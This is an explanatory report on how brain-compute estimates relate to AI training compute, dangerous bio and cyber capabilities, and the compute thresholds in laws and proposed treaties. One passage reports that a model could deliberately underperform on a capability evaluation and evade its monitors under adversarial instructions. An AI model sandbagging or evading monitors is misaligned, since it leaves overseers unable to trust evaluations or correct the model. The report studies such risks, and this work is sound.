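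This does not refute Carlsmith, who estimated how much compute would be enough for everything the brain does on cognitive tasks, including vision and the control of movement. Writing a proof does not show that a language model could carry a tray through a crowded room. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, so a whole-brain estimate includes a lot of compute for functions that a text-based system may never need. For the same reason, the calculation gives no estimate of the compute that a robot with human dexterity would need.

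Long reasoning raises the total amount of computation more than the rate. A million tokens of reasoning would take the model five and a half hours and about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, as much as a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in 74 seconds. The true total would be higher, because the simple formula leaves out the computation that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Running agents in parallel raises both the total and the rate. About 270 copies of the model would together use 10^15 FLOP/s, and a company that runs thousands of copies on one project would use far more than the estimate for a single brain.

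Counting hardware instead of operations also changes the comparison, as it did for the cortical microcircuit. Storing DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters at one byte each would take at least nine H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes apiece. Their combined peak capacity is about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or nine times Carlsmith's figure. A commercial service uses that capacity by handling many conversations on the same chips, but running a single conversation would still require all nine.

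A model that takes little compute to run can still take a lot to train. DeepSeek-V3 runs on far less compute than the brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, but its main training phase processed 14.8 trillion tokens, which at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about three times what a brain would perform in 32 years at the estimated rate.

### What a brain proves is possible

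Although its design differs from that of artificial networks, the human brain proves that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts and develop from a few decades of experience, with perhaps a few hundred million words of language. Over 32 years, 20 watts adds up to 5.6 megawatt-hours. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B draw up to 700 watts each, so in ninety days they could use 25 gigawatt-hours, about 4,500 times as much.

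Yudkowsky's objection that machines need not use resources as brains do does not refute this argument, which claims only that such efficiency is physically possible. Physiologists can measure the brain's energy use, and a child's exposure to language is fairly easy to estimate, but the limit on computation depends on the same uncertain assumptions as every other estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

The limit on data may be the most informative. If people can learn language and general reasoning from a tiny fraction of the text that today's models use, much more efficient training methods may be possible. The size of the genome limits how much of this learning evolution could have done in advance and passed on through the genes. At two bits each, its roughly 3 billion letters of DNA hold less than 800 megabytes, about a thousandth of the size of DeepSeek-V3's weights.

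Still, a short recipe can be very hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce this one, and nobody knows how much computation engineers would need to discover something as good. The brain is therefore a reason not to treat the compute used by current training methods as a minimum, but we can't infer from it when better methods will arrive or how much compute they will need.

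### Emulation as a route to capable AI

A working emulation of a human brain would directly link the compute needed for simulation to capability. It would do what the brain does, so any computer that could run it would be powerful enough for human abilities. If it copied a particular adult's brain, it would also contain what that person had learned and would need little training.

Hardware is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a human brain, because a company with enough money could already assemble a machine of roughly the right size. Schons estimates that the simplest simulation would need 20,000 GPUs, not many more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. At $2 an hour each, renting them would cost $40,000 an hour. Simulating neurons in more detail would cost more, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect memory and the links between chips to remain serious limits for mammalian brains.

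Simulated brains lack the data needed to set their neurons' parameters, which Schons calls the central challenge. Even a fairly simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 parameters. At 10,000 per neuron, a simulated human brain would have nearly 10^15 parameters, about a thousand times as many as the largest AI models of late 2025. Developers can train an AI model on text that already exists in digital form, but researchers have to collect the data for an emulation from living and dead tissue.

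Current optical methods can record about a million neurons in a mouse 20 times a second, or 2 × 10^7 measurements a second. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 700 times as many measurements for a mouse and nearly a million times as many for a human. Light penetrates less than a millimetre into brain tissue, so these methods can cover a whole brain only in very small animals such as worms, flies and young fish. For larger brains, researchers would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which Schons calls speculative.

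Wiring diagrams have become much cheaper. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. A new tracing program from Google reduces human proofreading roughly eightyfold. Mapping a human connectome for a billion dollars would still require the cost to fall to about one cent per neuron. Like the worm's map, the resulting map would also lack synaptic strengths and cell properties.

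Most people who say data are the bottleneck collect or model such data, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The worm is good evidence that they are right, since more computing power would not have helped there, but it is also a reason to be careful with their dates. Schons suggests that a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, but allows that the human date could be 20 to 50 years too early. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away, but its estimate is not independent, because it reports on the same project and one of the project's authors works at the institute.

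Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals and not to reproduce anyone's memories or personality. If combining the data also removed what those people had learned, the emulation would have to learn for itself, which would again require compute for training. At Schons's upper-end estimate of about 10^19 FLOP/s for a human simulation, a 32-year upbringing would take around 10^28 FLOP, thousands of times more than DeepSeek-V3's training. It would also take 32 years unless the simulation ran faster than real time, and it would need accurate rules for long-term learning, which neuroscientists do not yet have.

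AI might speed up parts of this work, especially tracing neurons and fitting models. Schons doubts that it will shorten the whole process as much, because faster computers cannot remove the time needed to prepare and image tissue. The Metaculus median for general AI is about 2033, well before Schons's date for a human emulation. If both forecasts are roughly right, AI with general human abilities will come from trained artificial networks long before anyone can emulate a human brain.

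## The training compute at which dangerous capabilities have appeared

Trained networks offer a direct test of the brain-based figures because they have already reached dangerous capabilities, decades before anyone expects to emulate a human brain. The simplest figure is 10^24 FLOP, the computation a brain performs while growing up if Carlsmith's central estimate is right. If that were the threshold, models should become dangerous once their training compute exceeds it.

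### Findings since 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models, because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help to people trying to make biological weapons. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its assistant that can operate a computer, as its first model at the High level in biology. It has also treated the GPT-5 series as High.

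OpenAI later treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to be treated that way (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). Seven months after that, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

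In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023. The table lists the main findings, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

| Date | Model | Finding | Training FLOP |
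|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out significant help with biological weapons | Not published |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology | Not published |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Treated as High in biology | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Treated as High in biology; OpenAI judged it below High in cyber | Not published |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in biology and cyber | Not published |
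| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Large jump in cyber; Anthropic decided against general release | Not published |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Large jump in cyber | Not published |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's narrower cyber tasks | Not published |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber | Not published |

Of the nine models, only GPT-5 has a training compute estimate, which Epoch AI grades "speculative". According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, an estimate with that grade has a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of 31 of the true value. For GPT-5, that range is about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

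Developers have disclosed some partial information about training compute. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling Astra's training run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. If each chip were only as fast as an H100 and ran for ninety days at 40 per cent of its peak, the total would be about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This estimate shows only the rough scale, because Astra's chips are newer and faster and OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted.

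### What the findings mean

Most of these findings are precautionary. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level in cybersecurity, but applied the label because the model had passed all three of the company's warning tests and OpenAI could no longer rule the capability out. The tests cover professional hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications, and complete attacks on an imitation network. OpenAI acknowledges that the imitation network has no defenders who might notice an intruder, and that a model could do very well on all three tests without being at the High level.

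In the biology tests for the same system card, every model did better than the median expert at troubleshooting virology experiments but worse at correcting errors in published laboratory procedures. Both tests consist of questions, so neither shows that a novice with a model's help could make anything. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers, to avoid underestimating what the model could do without its safeguards.

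The tests changed during the period the table covers. OpenAI introduced the imitation network in April 2025, replaced some of its hacking puzzles that July, and added network scenarios in August, in November and in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass, but most earlier models had taken different versions of the tests.

OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex, the immediate predecessor of GPT-5.3-Codex, fell short of High because it was not consistent enough. On the consistency test, it succeeded 87 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the two did equally well on the hacking puzzles. The date in the table marks when a gradually improving series of models crossed a threshold OpenAI had set, rather than a sudden change in what the models could do.

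Mythos Preview looks more like a real jump, though people dispute how large a jump it was. According to Epoch AI, sceptics argue that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's release brought no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence, because developers add safeguards and defenders also use the models. But reported capability is different from actual harm. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

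A low score on a capability evaluation may also become harder to trust. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers gave the model adversarial instructions to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being caught. This doesn't show that Astra hides abilities without such instructions.

### Setting the record against 10^24 FLOP

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. DeepSeek-V3 was one of them, with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers had reported a dangerous capability in only a handful of these models.

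(The count depends on what counts as a model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 as one, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Counting every released variant would give a higher number.)

The best evidence that a model can pass 10^24 FLOP without reaching OpenAI's High level of dangerous capability comes from gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with downloadable weights. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP and grades that estimate "confident", meaning probably right to within a factor of three. Since anyone would be able to retrain the model, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible before releasing it, training one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, but neither version reached High.

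GPT-4 was trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the compute of DeepSeek-V3's successors, and OpenAI never rated it High in any category. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, was presumably further below High in cyber than OpenAI's best models of 2025, which stayed below that level throughout the year. AISI found that the open-weight models of 2025, which anyone can download, trailed the closed frontier in cyber by six to ten months. Scher and colleagues also expected models at the 10^24 scale not to be dangerous with the algorithms of mid-2025. They had no motive to understate the danger, since they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

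A brain's lifetime of computation, taken as 10^24, was therefore not enough to produce these capabilities with the methods of 2023 to 2025. That figure is the middle of a range, and Carlsmith's full range for the brain gives lifetime figures from 10^22 to 10^26. The full range is too wide to serve as a useful warning threshold, because it includes both the training compute of GPT-3, which could hardly do arithmetic, and the central estimate for GPT-5.

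Cotra's adjusted version of the lifetime anchor, 10^28 FLOP, is too high to use as a danger level. The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if Astra's 100,000 chips were each five times as fast as an H100, they would need more than a year and a half at 40 per cent of their peak to perform 10^28 FLOP. A model almost certainly trained with less compute than that has reached OpenAI's highest level of concern in cyber. This doesn't refute Cotra's forecast, because she was estimating the compute for a model that transforms the economy, but it shows that severe misuse risk can come before that.

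On Epoch AI's central estimates, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would separate the two groups, but the estimates are too uncertain to support it. GPT-5 is above that threshold, while gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.3 × 10^25) are below. Epoch AI grades GPT-4's figure in its table as accurate to within a factor of ten, yet its guide to the grades uses GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, accurate to within a factor of 31. The threshold also fails completely when one more model is included.

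### The same ability with less training

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, very likely used more training compute than GPT-5, released six months later. OpenAI rated GPT-5 as High in biology but not GPT-4.5. Any compute threshold low enough to cover GPT-5 would therefore also have covered GPT-4.5, and a threshold set between the two would have covered only GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to advances in post-training, the stage after a model is pre-trained to predict text. Developers used to spend about a hundred times as much on pre-training as on post-training. From late 2024, they learned to use post-training to make models reason at length before answering, which Epoch AI estimates let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model that would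 have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train would need only $20 million for pre-training and the same $2 million for post-training.

The tenfold figure is rough, varies between benchmarks, and covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of that went on experiments, and OpenAI presumably learned from some of them how to train GPT-5 with so little compute. A developer that copied the resulting method could skip most of those experiments.

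The same pattern appears across companies. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, which is 150 for GPT-5. The table pairs earlier models with later ones that did at least as well with less training compute.

| Earlier model | FLOP | Score | Later model | FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
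| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

The first pair is the most secure comparison, since its two scores are far apart even allowing for their error ranges. The last pair has the largest difference in compute, at 86-fold, but the two estimates are uncertain enough that there may be no real difference. Grok 4 may also have used compute inefficiently even by the standards of its time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that people did not judge it markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some suspect it lacked training improvements other companies had made.

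These scores measure general ability. In cyber, the closest direct comparison is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On AISI's narrow tasks, which test single skills such as finding a flaw in a program, it did about as well in June 2026 as GPT-5.3-Codex had in February. It was weaker at long attacks, and CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Neither company has published its model's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4.7, which Z.ai released six months before GLM-5.2, used only 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so GLM-5.2 may well have needed less than GPT-5, but nobody outside Z.ai can confirm this.

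Compute still seems to matter. OpenAI trained its first Critical model in its first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, which fits Epoch AI's 2025 prediction that GPT-6 would return to larger training runs. The strongest capabilities seem to appear first at companies with enormous computers, and others then reach them with less compute.

### Distillation

One way to reach such capabilities is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had further trained open models from the Chinese company Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by the teacher, its R1 model. A student with 32 billion parameters then solved 73 per cent of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition. A model of the same size solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead gave it the kind of training that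 had produced R1's reasoning.

A smaller student, with 7 billion parameters, solved 56 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of the previous year. The student's original training used roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the lifetime figure, and the extra training added very little compute.

This example was in mathematics, where a program can check every answer and remove the wrong ones before the student is trained. Knowledge of how to handle a virus in a laboratory may be harder to pass on to a small model, which has less room to store facts. But the example shows that a model's training compute can be ambiguous. Training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and counting that towards the student's total would put the student above 10^24 FLOP instead of below it. Epoch AI raises the same question about large models that write training data for smaller ones, but does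 not answer it.

### Specialised biological models

A model that only has to handle biological sequences can work with far less training compute than a general-purpose model. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using genome language models, which learn to predict the next letter of DNA, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses.

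The models had about 7 billion parameters. The one with the most training had processed about 2.4 trillion letters, which by the usual formula took about 10^23 FLOP. That is a tenth of the lifetime figure and several hundred times less than the central estimate for GPT-5.

These viruses cannot infect people, and the developers had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the original training data. The work also required a skilled laboratory. The result is therefore not a dangerous capability in the sense of the first table, which mostly concerns chatbots helping people who lack expertise. It does show that software can help design a working virus at a level of compute where general language models were still harmless, so a threshold based on general models would not cover such software.

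### Computation after training

A model's ability also depends on how much computation its user spends on running it. The simplest way to spend more is to try again. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

OpenAI counts a hacking puzzle as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt would therefore solve it 72 per cent of the time if the attempts were independent. They are not fully independent, since a model that misunderstands a puzzle may do so every time. Repeated attempts also help much more in hacking than in biology, because an attacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked, while someone with twelve candidate laboratory procedures would have to carry out each one to test it.

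A model can also work for longer on a single attempt. AISI measures this with The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI lets each model process up to 100 million tokens and records how many steps it has completed as the token count rises. On average, GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until the eleventh, and then stalled.

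The run takes far less computation than training. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, DeepSeek-V3 would need about 7 × 10^18 FLOP to process 100 million tokens, or about 1/400,000 of the computation used to train it. This formula underestimates the computation, but the true figure would still be a very small fraction of the training compute. A user who stopped the run early would conclude that the model could do much less, even though its training compute would be the same.

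It is much less clear how far inference compute can replace training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons at length, but this is an illustration, with no measurement to support the hundredfold reduction. GLM-5.2's stall suggests that there are limits, although AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. When AISI raised the allowance on its narrow tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, each open model still matched the same closed model as before, so the additional tokens had not let weaker models catch up with stronger ones.

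Price may matter more than the token limit. AISI estimates that a full run of The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model ten runs, and V4-Pro got less far than the other two. But an attacker could run V4-Pro about seventy times for the price of one run with Opus.

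## Whether brain estimates can support a legal threshold

No law in force bases its compute threshold on an estimate of the brain's computation. Legislators took their figures from the largest AI models of 2023, and most people who propose international treaties have done much the same. A threshold is easy to derive from the brain, but the result lies close to almost all the figures already in use, so it gives little support to any one of them over the others.

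### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

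| Rule | Figure | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| European Commission guidelines on the Act | 10^23 FLOP | A sign that a model is general-purpose at all | In use |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar duties | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
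| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Risk-management duties | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^20 per second for clusters | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |

Britain has no statutory figure. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

When EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, the European Commission explained that it covered the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, just above the threshold. The White House's executive order set a threshold of 10^26, which Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes as larger than any training run up to then. Belfield expected the figure to rise so that it would only ever affect a few systems. The order gave no reason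 for its numbers, which were to apply only until the Commerce Department worked out better ones.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the order's test for clusters was a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100 chips have that capacity at their peak. Running at 40 per cent of peak, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. The capacity figure therefore identified clusters that could complete a reportable training run within weeks. It has no obvious connection with the brain, since it is a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's range.

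The order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The genome models that researchers used in 2025 to design working viruses would have been right at that threshold.

None of these provisions mentions the brain. The EU's recital on the subject does list algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the number later, and the Commission can change it without new legislation. But there are reasons to move it in either direction. Ansari notes that the compute used for the largest models has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more developers, which is one reason Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's figure to 10^26 FLOP. Algorithms are also improving. If they need two-thirds less compute each year than the year before, a developer in December 2026 could match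 a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and a threshold meant to catch that level of ability would have to come down. Which way the number should move depends on whether a legislature wants to regulate the largest developers or a fixed level of ability.

### Treaty proposals and their speed limits

Proposed treaties go further than these laws, because most of them would ban training above some amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the figures from four of them: the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which describes a "pause button" for AI training; *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2023), an essay that argues against building superhuman general-purpose AI.

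| Proposal | Training ban (FLOP) | Training needs a licence or monitoring (FLOP) | Speed ban (FLOP/s) | Speed needs a licence or monitoring (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | None | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

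Scher and colleagues also propose a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, for further training of existing models. Many of those models can be freely downloaded, so a treaty could not stop people from using them but might stop anyone from improving them much.

The strictest of these proposals has the best-documented reasons. In a post about its thresholds, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work) says that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It therefore set the ban a little below the training compute of near-frontier models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, partly to allow for better algorithms in the year or two before a treaty could take effect. It set the monitoring threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross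 it by accident. A reader of the post suggested that the thresholds in existing laws were based on political feasibility, not on any analysis of safety, and MIRI agreed that its own post was meant to supply that analysis.

The limit of 16 H100s has an even more practical basis. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and individuals rarely own them. Their combined speed of 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s happens to be close to the 10^16 FLOP/s that Cotra used for a brain-sized AI model. If Scher and colleagues had not given their reasons, readers could easily have thought the limit was meant to allow each unmonitored building only enough computing power to match one human brain.

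Aguirre mentions the brain only in a footnote. The main argument again starts from GPT-4, which Aguirre took as a sign that about 10^25 FLOP is enough to compete with people on many intellectual tasks. The cap of 10^27 FLOP was simply higher than the training compute of any model at the time. (It may no longer be. If the 100,000 chips OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra were each five times as fast as an H100, they could reach 10^27 FLOP in about two months.) The speed limits follow from the training limits, since at both levels a cluster running at the speed limit would take 10^7 seconds, or about four months, to reach the training limit.

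The footnote describes two coincidences. GPT-4 seemed to need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to produce text at the speed of human thought, which matches common estimates for the brain. Also, 10^16 FLOP/s for 30 years is about 10^25 FLOP, which is the compute used to train GPT-4, according to an earlier version, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*.

The first coincidence is almost certainly an error. It relies on a leaked figure of 560 trillion FLOP per token, which Aguirre multiplied by seven tokens a second. At the usual 2 FLOP per active parameter, GPT-4 would have needed 280 trillion active parameters, over 400 times DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count. The leaked figure was probably meant to be 560 billion. With that correction, GPT-4 needed about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Llama 3.1 405B, Aguirre's second example, needed about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s by the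 same rule. The second coincidence holds, but only with the higher of Aguirre's two brain figures, 10^15 FLOP/s, which gives about 10^24 FLOP over thirty years.

Miotti and colleagues' lower speed limit, 10^17 FLOP/s, equals the top of Carlsmith's range. Koopmanschap and Barten report the number but give no reason for it. But at both of Miotti and colleagues' levels, the training limit equals 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, of computing at the speed limit. This suggests that they too chose the speeds to control how long a forbidden training run would take, which would explain the figures without a brain estimate.

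### A threshold derived from the brain

Multiplying Carlsmith's brain estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s by the billion seconds of a human upbringing gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The EU's threshold lies inside this range and the American one is at its upper edge, so the range is no basis for choosing between them. Dividing any threshold by a billion seconds gives the brain estimate that would justify it.

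| Threshold (FLOP) | Who uses it | Brain estimate needed (FLOP/s) | Who has published about that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues, for monitoring | 10^13 | Carlsmith, low end |
| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines | 10^14 | Kurzweil, 2005, lower figure |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues, for a ban | 10^15 | Carlsmith, central figure |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 10^16 | Merkle, 1989 |
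| 10^26 | California, New York, South Korea | 10^17 | Bostrom, 1998 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 |

Every threshold anyone has seriously proposed has a published brain estimate to support it, so a company that wanted a higher threshold and a campaigner who wanted a lower one could each cite an expert. The range could be even wider. AI Impacts reports that Eric Drexler put the brain's basic functional capacity below 10^15 FLOP/s, which would mean less than 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime. The most detailed of Sandberg and Bostrom's three main levels of emulation, at 10^25 FLOP/s, would mean 10^34 FLOP. A hundred thousand H100s running at full speed would need about three million years to reach that total, so a law that used it as a threshold would never apply to anyone.

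The two ends of Carlsmith's range would also produce very different laws. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent of peak speed, 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000 on H100s, so a law with that threshold would cover university groups and small firms. 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, which only a few companies and governments can afford.

The brain figure still has some use as a rough check. Every other threshold is based on the AI models of a particular year, and so depends on that year's methods. The brain is evidence from outside the industry that general intelligence can develop with perhaps 10^24 FLOP of learning. This gives legislators a good reason to doubt any claim that nothing below 10^26 FLOP could ever be dangerous. The check also rules out absurd thresholds at both extremes, such as 10^15 FLOP, which one H100 passes in about a second. It has not been badly wrong so far, but only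 because Carlsmith's range is wide enough to include everything from GPT-3 to the central estimate for GPT-5.

The objections are stronger, and probably rule out any use of the estimate in law. The estimate describes how much compute would be enough to match a brain, not the minimum needed to produce a dangerous system. A dangerous system also doesn't have to match a whole brain, since helping with a cyberattack, for example, doesn't require balance or colour vision. Finally, the estimate doesn't change as algorithms improve, so even if 10^24 had been right for 2023 methods, it would be too high for 2026 methods.

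Most importantly, regulators no longer need a method as indirect as brain estimates, because they can compare the training compute of real models with what those models can do. That evidence is poor, but Epoch AI's better estimates of a model's compute are probably right to within a factor of three. Carlsmith's range for the brain spans a factor of ten thousand, and it doesn't include the uncertainty about how a person's upbringing relates to the training of an AI model.

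### How neuromorphic operations would count

A compute threshold also needs a rule for counting, and spiking networks show how much can depend on it. Take a network of 10^9 synapses that advances in steps of 1 ms and whose neurons fire three times a second. If a program updates every synapse at every step, with one multiplication and one addition each, the dense count is:

10^9 × 1,000 × 2 = 2 × 10^12 operations per second

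If it does one addition for each synapse that a spike reaches, the event count is:

10^9 × 3 × 1 = 3 × 10^9 operations per second

The dense count is nearly 700 times the event count. The event count leaves out the neurons, but they make little difference. At 3,900 synapses per neuron, as in the cortical microcircuit, there would be about 256,000 neurons, and updating them would add 1.5 × 10^9 operations a second. The dense count depends on the time step the programmer chooses. With steps of 0.1 ms it would be ten times higher, although the network and its spikes would be much the same.

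A network with 10^14 synapses, running in real time, would pass the EU's threshold after 19 months by the dense count and after about a thousand years by the event count.

The legal texts differ in what they count:

| Text | Definition | A spiking network on a chip that uses only integers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mathematical operations or assignments that involve floating-point numbers | Zero, if a court reads it literally |
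| Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 | Integer or floating-point operations | Every addition the chip performs |
| Scher and colleagues | The equivalent in 16-bit floating-point operations, or all operations in the format used, whichever is higher | At least every addition the chip performs |

Aguirre's accounting rules, set out in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, are broader. They count every digital computation that could have changed the model's output, "in FLOP or other units". Even these rules would leave out most of the computation in BrainScaleS, because its neurons are analogue circuits.

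None of these definitions covers operations that a chip skips. The natural reading is that skipped operations don't count, which favours using the event count for neuromorphic hardware. But a GPU that ran the same network as full matrix multiplications would perform every operation in the dense count. Two developers could therefore train identical networks and report totals that differ several hundredfold.

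Limits on hardware raise the same problem. Scher and colleagues measure a cluster in H100-equivalents, based on its multiplications per second and the number of bits in each. Intel's Hala Point equals about ten H100s when measured by its 8-bit operations, but its stated peak in synaptic operations equals less than half an H100 if each operation counts as one FLOP. Their draft also covers only chips made at the 28 nm process node or a more advanced one, so it would exclude the original SpiNNaker (130 nm) and BrainScaleS (180 nm).

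Their second test, which measures memory, suits spiking networks better because a network has to store its synapses whether or not they are active. It requires monitoring of any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, however fast they are. At seven bytes per synapse, that is enough for about 180 billion synapses. Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest memory operations per second as a secondary measure, but they consider it too variable to trigger a pause by itself.

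For now the gap has no practical effect. Nobody has trained a competitive large model on neuromorphic hardware, and today's neuromorphic machines are too small to reach a threshold under any rule. At its peak speed, Hala Point would need about 16 years to perform 10^25 8-bit operations and more than 800 years to perform 10^25 synaptic operations. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would probably have to change if a new approach to AI relied less on specialised chips.

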